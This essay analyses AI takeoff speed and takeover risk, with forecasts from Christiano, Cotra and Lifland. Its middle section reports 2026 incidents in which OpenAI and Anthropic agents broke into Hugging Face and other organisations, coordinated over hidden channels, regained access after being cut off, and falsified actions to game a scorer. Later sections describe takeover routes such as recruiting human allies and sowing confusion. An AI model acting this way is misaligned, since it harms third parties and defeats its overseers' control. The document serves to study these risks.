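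The overall success rate could also rise or fall because researchers change which tasks they delegate, even if the agents are no better or worse at each task. According to Infobae, OpenAI warned that this may explain some of the rise in success. OpenAI reported in September that staff were using agents much more for technical help and for monitoring training runs, which are among the tasks agents do best. Suppose a team splits its delegated work equally between monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and code for serving models, where they succeed 25% of the time. The overall success rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to 70% of the work, the rate rises to 63% without any improvement in the agents.

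Users giving agents more ambitious work has the opposite effect. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual Codex users who gave it at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold between January and June. If people also pick harder jobs among those of any given length, success rates will understate how much agents have improved. Running every new model on the same set of real tasks would remove both effects.

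So far, the evidence for a widening gap is suggestive at 80% success and weak at 50%. A fast takeoff could happen at a 50% success rate if people or software can easily catch the failures, but an agent that has to avoid mistakes nobody will correct needs the 80% rate.

### Work without an answer key

Long research projects are the hardest test of working alone, because nobody knows at the start which approach will succeed. In 2026, METR tested agents on part of one such project, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes the results. METR calculated the budget at which agents and people would achieve the same improvement, rather than grading agents as pass or fail. Agents are better value below that budget, and people are better value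 above it.

Six models tried to speed up a training process that people had already improved many times, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made the training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain, but it called this figure very uncertain. The budgets at which agents and people broke even ranged from $0 to $3,300. Agents were good value for small improvements but fell behind people as the budget grew, as one would expect if agents are better at carrying out ideas than at finding them.

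Peter Kirgis and colleagues looked at this more directly in July 2026, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down the papers' main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars of computing and model use to answer those questions and write their own papers. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training or found them online.

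The agents did the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers without hesitation. Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours reading the logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, even though they could see the remaining budget and had been told to use it.

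The agents also had AI reviewers, which spotted many of the problems that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats to their existing findings. An automatic check is therefore not enough to replace a supervisor if the agent can't fix the problems the check finds. This weakens the case that AI reviewers will soon make long unsupervised projects work.

Two papers are very little evidence, and the method somewhat favours people, because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might prefer the approach they had taken themselves. The study also came before GPT-6 Astra. The results show that agents could do days of research engineering without producing research that experts would accept, but they do not show how this has changed over time.

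By contrast, AI agents completed a large software project in 2026, rewriting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in 11 days. A rewrite suits agents unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do, and they can compare the two as often as they like. They need little of the judgment that failed in the two papers. The 11 days can't be converted into a time horizon, because they are calendar time, during which many agents can work at once. Still, agents can already complete a project far too big for one person to finish in two weeks when a machine can check most of the work.

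## How soon is a capable system given, or does it take, the freedom to act?

People decide how much freedom an AI system gets, and they can grant it before or after the system becomes reliable. OpenAI's researchers give agents two-to-four-hour jobs that the agents fail more than half the time, while over three quarters of American firms report no use of AI, even for work it does well. In 2026, agents also did more than anyone had allowed.

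Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that AI companies track these decisions, for instance by keeping lists of what their systems have permission to do. They also distinguish a company's ability to oversee its AI from the oversight it carries out. A company can have good monitoring tools and leave them off because they cost money or take time, which is roughly what OpenAI did in the summer of 2026.

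### Permission inside the laboratories

Developers use new models before anyone else can buy them. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on the intelligence explosion, cite Anthropic's figures on its own use of AI. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. It completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the level is uncertain, though the rating error would have needed to grow very quickly to explain the whole rise.

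OpenAI uses agents that can run code to train, evaluate and secure its next models. The agents got this access early, though it is the kind a cautious outsider might withhold longest. A laboratory using its own agents has no supplier to vet or customer to persuade, and its staff already know the tools.

### Permission in the rest of the economy

Other firms are moving more slowly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The share of US businesses telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, half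 a percentage point a month, it would take more than four and a half years to reach 50%. New technologies often spread faster after a slow start, so the wait could be shorter. But these figures overstate how much freedom AI has in the economy, because a firm can use AI without letting it do anything unsupervised.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI systems to keep gaining autonomy slowly. They argue that adoption and diffusion can go only as fast as people and institutions change how they work. Workers have to learn what a tool is good for, managers have to reorganise jobs around it, and lawmakers have to decide who is liable when it fails.

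Better models do little to shorten those steps, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. After such a failure, hospitals reasonably want evidence from real patients, which takes time to collect. Even when people adopt a tool quickly, they may not use it much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also expect firms to insist on control for commercial reasons, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth using.

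The Census and McKinsey figures fit this argument well, but it is much weaker inside an AI company, which can use a better model without waiting for a hospital or bank to adopt it. Chan and colleagues point out that the company can put the model to work on its own research almost immediately, and that a great deal of automation could happen there without outsiders seeing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that even a highly capable model in a data centre can't act in the outside world until people give it access. That holds as long as the people in charge of deployment control how quickly this happens, and in 2026 they did not always do so.

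### Agents that went further than their permission

The best-documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. All of them happened while the companies were training or testing models:

| Agents | When | What they reached | Time until someone at the developer noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one run | January 2026 | Outside organisations' systems | About seven months |
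| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | April 2026 or later | One company's credentials and several hundred rows of its data | Up to three months |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | April 2026 or later | 15 computers that installed its malicious software, and a security firm's database | Up to three months |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, one run | April 2026 or later | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Up to three months |
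| OpenAI agents in training | From May 2026 | The open internet and other people's Hugging Face credentials | About two weeks |
| About 700 OpenAI agents in testing | July 11–13, 2026 | Hugging Face's production systems | Eight days |

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was by far the largest of these incidents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

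Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI began the reinforcement learning runs for this and several other models in May and June, and agents using the model were active by June 26. The model had therefore been in that training for between two and ten weeks when the attack began. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, but with fewer safeguards than customers get.

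According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several of the company's clusters in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets, all apparently connected with the tests they were taking, according to Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

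Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company caught the intrusion, largely with its own AI. The company cut off the attackers on July 13, two days after they got in, and used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events within hours. Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own computers. It published its account on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible.

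OpenAI did not know either that its agents were responsible. On July 17 it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about activity on its own network started the investigation that identified its agents as the source.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. Around May 26, a team inside the company saw agents communicating and reaching the internet. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Better detection would not have helped much on June 27, because people had already found the problem and misjudged it.

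Anthropic's four cases each involved a single agent. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three of them only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. The review missed the fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR.

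### What the agents were trying to do

In OpenAI's ExploitGym test, agents must break into software and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves. The agents would not give up on them, and OpenAI describes the agents' search for solutions online as a main cause of the attack.

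METR reached a slightly different conclusion, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents knew they had gone outside their task. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised, but joined anyway because it might help the group. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from copying private data.

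In about 7% of the records METR examined, an agent had falsified actions. The agents were practising ways to fool the automated scorer, and METR saw no sign that they meant to deceive people. But the falsified actions would also mislead a person who relied on these records.

A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence. Anthropic's prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In July, Anthropic accepted Claude's written reasoning that the targets were simulated, and called the incidents closer to operational failures than failures of alignment. It withdrew that judgment in a fuller assessment in September, after researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points within the incident, editing the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more risk of real harm but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence left no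 doubt that the internet was real.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It still found no coordination, no attempt to escape oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task. That is somewhat reassuring, but a system can break into a company without having goals of its own. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

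### Early, but not lasting

Unlike in the invented timetable at the start, the models in these incidents had access before they were reliable, and in several cases before they were on sale.

Reliability matters less when many agents can try and failure does them little harm. An employer could not use an agent that failed 999 times out of 1,000. But suppose 1,200 agents with that failure rate independently look for a way out of their test environment. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%, and this kind of intrusion needs only one success. At OpenAI, agents that found something shared it with the rest.

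The settings were unusually permissive. Developers switch off safeguards in cybersecurity tests to find out the most a model can do, and Anthropic's test environments were connected to the open internet by mistake. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public product can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, these are OpenAI's own tests, made with hindsight, and one of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

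Incidents this serious were also rare at Anthropic. The first three involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, about one in 23,500. Anthropic chose those runs because they might have had internet access, so the rate among runs that did have it could be much higher. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as bad.

The incidents matter even though safeguards were lowered, because every powerful model is trained and tested before its developer knows what it can do, and developers will keep wanting to measure a model's full ability. Investigators from METR and Redwood told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

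None of the agents kept the access they had gained. A large share of the OpenAI agents' runs ended simultaneously early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. Agents still had access inside OpenAI, where they gained administrator rights over a research cluster on July 19. On July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and began rebuilding the systems.

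The agents acted much faster than OpenAI responded, which is the most worrying part for anyone expecting a fast takeoff. They spread through Hugging Face in under 13 hours, and OpenAI didn't notice until eight days after the attack began. It now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the staff on call on June 27 had followed that rule, they would probably have stopped the run.

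### Taking permission back

OpenAI's first attempt to cut off its agents' access failed. On July 5 it shut down the service agents had been using to communicate, then restricted and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board. Some of them came from a model trained while the old board existed, so they may have learned to communicate this way in training.

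In a second attempt that went further, OpenAI stopped the tests and, by July 25, had ended all training and use of the model. On July 29 it found and shut down another version from the same family that it had missed, which was still receiving a little traffic.

The companies then held back other models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Anthropic had stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it first saw signs of a problem. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

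In September OpenAI announced a broader pause. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in training had got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever those models had access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

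Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a developer denying a capable system the freedom to act before an accident with that system forced the decision.

The refusals have not lasted long so far. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, a month after OpenAI had planned to release the model it held back. In October, soon after the broadest pause, OpenAI's researchers were using agents far more than they had in May.

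## How long would it take to get from autonomous action to takeover?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 kept their access for two days, whereas a takeover would have to last. Nobody has seen a takeover, so there is no trend to extrapolate, and estimates of how long one would take rest on arguments. The estimates also differ because people are predicting when different events will happen.

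### What people mean by losing control

Lifland wrote in November 2026 that he was "very worried that humanity might no longer be in control" of its future within 3 to 12 months. In some of the reactions Zvi Mowshowitz collected, one reader asked what the phrase meant and whether, for example, AI systems would stop people from shutting them down. An OpenAI employee answered that some people use it as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence.

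In its narrowest sense, takeover means that people cannot shut down a particular system. OpenAI briefly had this problem in July, when agents got back online three days after it first tried to cut them off. Chan and colleagues warn that more capable systems might keep running outside their developer's infrastructure, in networks that people struggle to contain. That would be a serious failure, but it would not by itself give the systems power over anything else. The Conficker worm, a malicious program from 2008, was still infecting computers a decade later but never gained power over people.

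A takeover would go far beyond autonomous action. Christiano described one in the first of his 2026 Hinton Lectures, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. In his description, AI systems would pursue goals and control what happens on Earth, as people do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

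People could also lose their influence without an AI system seizing power. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. If AI took over these roles one at a time, each replacement might save money and harm nobody, yet people would lose the leverage that comes from being needed. The change could reinforce itself, because companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits lobbying for laws that suited them. David Duvenaud, a co-author, discusses this possibility in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*.

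Votes, property rights and taxes on AI companies might protect people for a long time, but only while courts and governments enforce them. The argument is about what happens when those institutions need people less.

A society might give up control on purpose. Mowshowitz opposes handing the future to AI, but he expects strong pressure to do so once superintelligence exists.

We can't infer the date of one of these events from the date of another. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, the *AI 2027* scenario reaches AGI by 2027 and takeover by 2030. In such a scenario, people might lose their last chance to change course long before anyone could see who was in charge. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. His estimate is compatible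 with Lifland's worry about the coming year, because people can lose control without dying.

### How a small lead could become decisive

Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let one project dominate the world completely. He thought the chance of such a lead depended on how long takeoff lasts compared with how far apart the competitors are. If the leading project is six months ahead and takeoff lasts six weeks, the leader completes its takeoff before the second project begins its own. If takeoff lasts thirty years, the others have time to copy the leader's methods, hire its staff or join forces against it.

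Faster progress also makes the same head start worth more. Suppose two projects follow the same path, with one of them six months behind:

| Ability doubles every | The leader's systems are ahead by |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 2 months | 8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, because being 64 times as capable in a data centre does not automatically bring better weapons. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would happen in each calendar year if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields.

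On the fast view, better software alone produces vastly superhuman AI within months. That AI then needs only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI has to automate its whole physical supply chain before progress explodes, but that still takes only years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all.

A six-month lead would amount to roughly five years of technology if each calendar year brought ten years of progress, and 500 years if it brought a thousand. Cotra thinks a lead of centuries in weapons technology would probably be decisive, but five years might not be. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders had moral and political reasons for restraint that an AI system might not share.

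A state might not need new physical weapons to gain a decisive advantage. Chan and colleagues suggest that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one in cyberspace, and that rivals who saw this coming might act first. They also suggest that the spread of the technology could help preserve checks on power, and that better defences could make relations between states more stable.

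Theft could also eliminate a lead. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano warns that China could steal a superintelligent system in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Its developer would then find it much harder to slow down, even if its models were going wrong. Theft would make it less likely that one country dominates the others, but more likely that both keep running systems they cannot control.

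### The estimates of November 2026

The most detailed of the short estimates come from Christiano, who had long expected a slow takeoff. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, but he was speaking for himself in the lectures and the interview. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes the interview at length. Christiano's figures cover different events and depend on different conditions:

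| Event | Period | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Within three years | "High risk", without a number | Realistic policy responses |
| AI takeover | Not stated | About 50% | Developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way |
| Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | Within a year | About 1 in 3 | Development does not slow |
| Loss of control | Within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% | None stated |
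| Loss of control | Within a year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much |

Christiano's numbers fit together fairly well. If superintelligence has a 1 in 3 chance of arriving within a year, and half of such rushed attempts end in takeover, the chance of takeover within the year is about 17%, assuming nobody slows down. He can therefore call the danger urgent without expecting a takeover in the next year. His estimates could still be wrong, even though they are consistent with each other.

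Christiano told his audience that any number he gave was a subjective opinion, because he had no quantitative model and no set of past cases to compare with. He also gave different timeframes on the two evenings, speaking of meaningful risk within six to 12 months on the first and six to 18 months on the second, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

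His views have changed a lot. When Patel interviewed him in 2023, he gave very powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and explosive growth followed at once, that would be a fast takeoff by his own 2018 test, because world output would not first have doubled over a four-year period. He told Patel that his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress. He had recently changed his mind because of AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and because of METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic.

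His argument begins with AI taking over AI research. In a September statement, he argued that six months of full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the field had made since the invention of the transformer nearly a decade earlier, according to Raj's summary in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. But Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* reports that he expected full automation to take from several months to several years, so those six months may not begin for years.

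He has one recent reason to think they could begin soon. BetaKit reports that in October 2026, AI drove a burst of advances in mathematics that in his view surpassed those of the previous decade. He thinks machine learning could advance as quickly, though it is messier and depends more on computing power.

Developers train models by rewarding high scores, and Christiano expects the models to keep seeking high scores in the real world. He argues that a system with that aim has a reason to seize whatever produces the score, then to stop people from correcting the score and to gain enough power to protect what it has seized. If a much more capable successor did what the agents did in July, he argues, humanity might find it hard to recover.

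Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning but suspects that many people doubt its last step, from compromising a company to taking over the world. He lists several ways the outcome could be better. The system might get its reward and stop seeking further control, or decide that continuing was too risky. People might notice the problem while they could still fix it.

The July attack is evidence only for the early steps, since the agents were mainly targeting the scorer. In his introduction to the lectures, Rob Wiblin points out that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Nobody knows whether more capable agents would develop either trait, and the short estimates depend heavily on the answer.

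If AI goes through a feedback loop of improving itself, Cotra expects the resulting systems to be able to develop new weapons very quickly and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict", as Mother Jones quotes her. She gave no probability for the loop, and her statement does not imply that the systems would start a conflict. The warning has a date only when combined with her separate remark about superintelligence within a year.

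Lifland gave no probability either. He wrote that people "might" lose control, after his group had moved its forecast for automated AI research forward to 2027. According to Mowshowitz, the group worries that AI systems doing all the research would probably produce increasingly misaligned successors. People's decisions could then stop mattering while they remained formally in charge and daily life went on as usual. Such a loss of control is easier to reach within a year than a visible overthrow, and harder to confirm afterwards. Mowshowitz considers it a realistic but unlikely possibility for 2027.

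### What software can do without factories

An AI system with an internet connection can send messages, move money, write programs, break into computers and hire people, but it can't repair a power line, replace a broken chip or guard a building. People do that work today, so an AI system that lost their cooperation would soon lose its electricity and hardware.

AI systems could take over by two broad routes. They could gain political power and keep people working by paying, deceiving or threatening them, or they could wait until robots had made human workers unnecessary. The first route needs no new factories and could be quick, as human coups sometimes are, while the second is limited by how fast industry can grow. Human extinction would almost always come by the second route, because a system that wanted to survive would need machines to maintain it. Warnings about the next 6 to 12 months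 therefore make most sense if they refer to the first route.

In his interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo expects that once AGI exists inside data centres, the main bottleneck will be its lack of bodies and infrastructure. He forecasts a rapid transformation of the economy to remove that bottleneck. This helps explain why the *AI 2027* scenario has up to three years between AGI and takeover.

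Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses a possible "century in a decade" of progress after an intelligence explosion. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* compares this to making every discovery of the twentieth century between 1900 and 1910. This pace would transform society, but it averages ten years of progress per calendar year, far slower than Cotra's fast view implies.

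80,000 Hours suggests that car factories could be converted to make robots. They make about 90 million cars a year, and after conversion they might make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. American car makers switched to making military aircraft in the Second World War, but the switch took years. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and reached a rate of about one bomber an hour in 1944. AI planners might be faster, but pouring concrete, making machine tools and training crews would still take time.

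Once robots can build more robots, growth can compound. In a model by Epoch AI, general-purpose robots costing under $10,000 each would raise economic growth to about 30% a year, doubling output roughly every two years and eight months. Although very fast for an economy, that growth would be much too slow to bring about a takeover within a year.

The ultimate limit could be far higher. 80,000 Hours notes that fruit flies copy a brain and a tiny body in about a week, and cites a Forethought estimate that 5% of solar energy could run 100 trillion robots. These figures indicate that physics permits very fast growth, but they don't show how soon a real factory could approach that rate.

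According to 80,000 Hours, people who expect a faster takeoff think improving algorithms will drive an intelligence explosion over 3 to 12 months, with industry speeding up afterwards. They worry most about a sudden loss of control. People who expect a slower takeoff think chips and robots will drive the change over 5 to 20 years, and worry most about gradual disempowerment. The disagreement about physical limits therefore affects which kind of loss people should prepare for and when.

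Those limits can slow defenders more than attackers. Chan and colleagues compare viruses, which spread by themselves, with vaccines, which people have to manufacture, distribute and administer. AI might speed up the design of both, but the slow physical work falls mainly on the defenders. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both mostly digital and could keep pace with each other.

### Does greater intelligence bring power?

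Many critics accept that AI could become extremely capable but deny that this would enable it to take over. The most intelligent people seldom run countries. Presidents and generals have power because others obey them, and a brilliant adviser whom everyone ignores has little. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the ability to change the world matters more than intelligence, and that people have always used technology, now including AI, to increase this ability. On this view, AI systems would face people equipped with AI of their own.

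Chan and colleagues accept part of this. They write that even AI that was superhuman in every field might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory compliance all take time. AI could also become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it was superhuman at everything else, which would give society longer to respond.

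According to Antena 3, Gary Marcus told Business Insider that he sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity disappears, though he thinks AI could make cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation worse. His objection to near-term extinction scenarios is strong because AI still depends so much on people, but it is weaker against the kind of takeover Christiano describes, in which AI systems might keep most people alive because the systems need them.

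Christiano answers the general objection by pointing to how many AIs there could be and how much of society's thinking they could do. In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he accepted the comparison between a misaligned AI and a bad employee, but asked listeners to imagine a society in which machines do virtually all the important thinking and there are ten bad employees for every human. He said such a society might still find ways to thwart them, but it would have put itself in a very bad position. He now thinks this situation could be close. According to BetaKit, he said that if progress since 2018 is any guide, billions of AI systems could outperform the best people at everything in four years.

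Institutions can resist a takeover as long as it depends on human cooperation. In August 1991, leading Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. They had the army and the secret police on their side, but soldiers refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Automation would weaken this protection, since software can carry out orders that soldiers and officials might refuse. Chan and colleagues make the same point about human plotters, who would need fewer willing people if AI performed key functions of the state. Gradual disempowerment could therefore make a sudden takeover easier.

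AI systems might also win people over. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano expects a system that resisted control to recruit human allies and play groups with conflicting goals against one another. If a government tried to shut it down, an ordinary person might not know whether the AI was the problem or whether the government or a technology company was abusing its power. Governments and companies do abuse power, so even sensible people could be confused. This confusion would delay the authorities, and Christiano thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months.

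The same uncertainty applies to defenders' AI. Hugging Face used AI to catch the July intrusion, and thousands of automated defenders could watch for trouble far more closely than people can. That works if the defending systems are trustworthy, but Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and warn that misaligned systems could corrupt the development of their successors. Models can also recognise some tests and adjust their behaviour, so good test results are limited evidence that a defender will behave well in a real emergency. Attackers have a similar problem, because many AI systems with different makers and aims would have to cooperate without any of them exposing the others. Even in July, a few agents refused to join in.

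In late 2026, armies, power companies and courts still depend mostly on people. To take over within 6 to 12 months, AI systems would have to deceive, persuade or coerce many of these people, or bypass them through computer systems they could not restore. Christiano and Cotra describe systems that might be able to do this, but neither their figures nor the July attack shows how long it would take.

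## Are the estimates overconfident?

Nobody can check a forecast of takeover yet, but most build on predictions about AI progress, some of which can now be compared with what happened. If a forecaster gives 80% ranges, about 80 in 100 true answers should fall inside them. If only 50 do, the ranges are too narrow. If most of the misses fall on the same side, the forecasts are also centred too high or too low. Forecasters can also overreact to new evidence, so that they are often badly wrong even if they are about right on average.

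Both fast and slow forecasts can be overconfident, though people mostly criticize the fast ones for it. Someone who is sure that AI won't transform anything before 2045 is also giving a narrow range, and can also overreact to news such as a disappointing product launch. It is hard to test either side's calibration (how well stated probabilities match how often the events happen) because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, few of the field's forecasts have resolved.

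### How *AI 2027* has done

In 2021, before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo published a blog post predicting how AI would develop over the next five years. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, says in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that Kokotajlo had got nearly everything right up to then, with three errors. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that never came. The record is impressive, but people remember the post because it turned out well, and similar posts that turned out badly are easy to forget.

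In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. A later grading put the figure at about 75%. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 35 months, moving the arrival to March 2028. At 75%, the coder would arrive in about November 2027.

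On this evidence, the scenario was too fast, but not by much for a prediction of this kind. One part of the grade is also shaky, because it compares the scenario with estimates of how much AI was helping researchers, and the authors had lowered their own estimate of that help since writing the scenario. One of them commented that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

By November 2026, the scenario appeared to have underestimated how much AI was speeding up progress. METR's report on Anthropic implies a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts five months ahead of the scenario. This can be consistent with the earlier finding, which averages many measures from 2025, because the new one concerns only the speed-up from AI in late 2026. But the new finding depends on one redacted study. A total acceleration of 1.3 times would not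 have surprised METR. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its speed-up would be about 1.24 times, and the five-month lead would shrink or disappear.

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the definition includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Today's models have produced striking mathematics, but they still fail at many jobs that an ordinary researcher finishes in a morning. Unless that changes within a few months, the forecast will have been too early, though perhaps by only a year or two.

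### What two forecasters have believed

The AI Futures Project publishes its members' forecasts, so readers can see how their opinions have changed. The milestones they forecast have changed too. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to code. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all AI research better than the best people, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) could automate all white-collar work.

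| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | not given |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | not given | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

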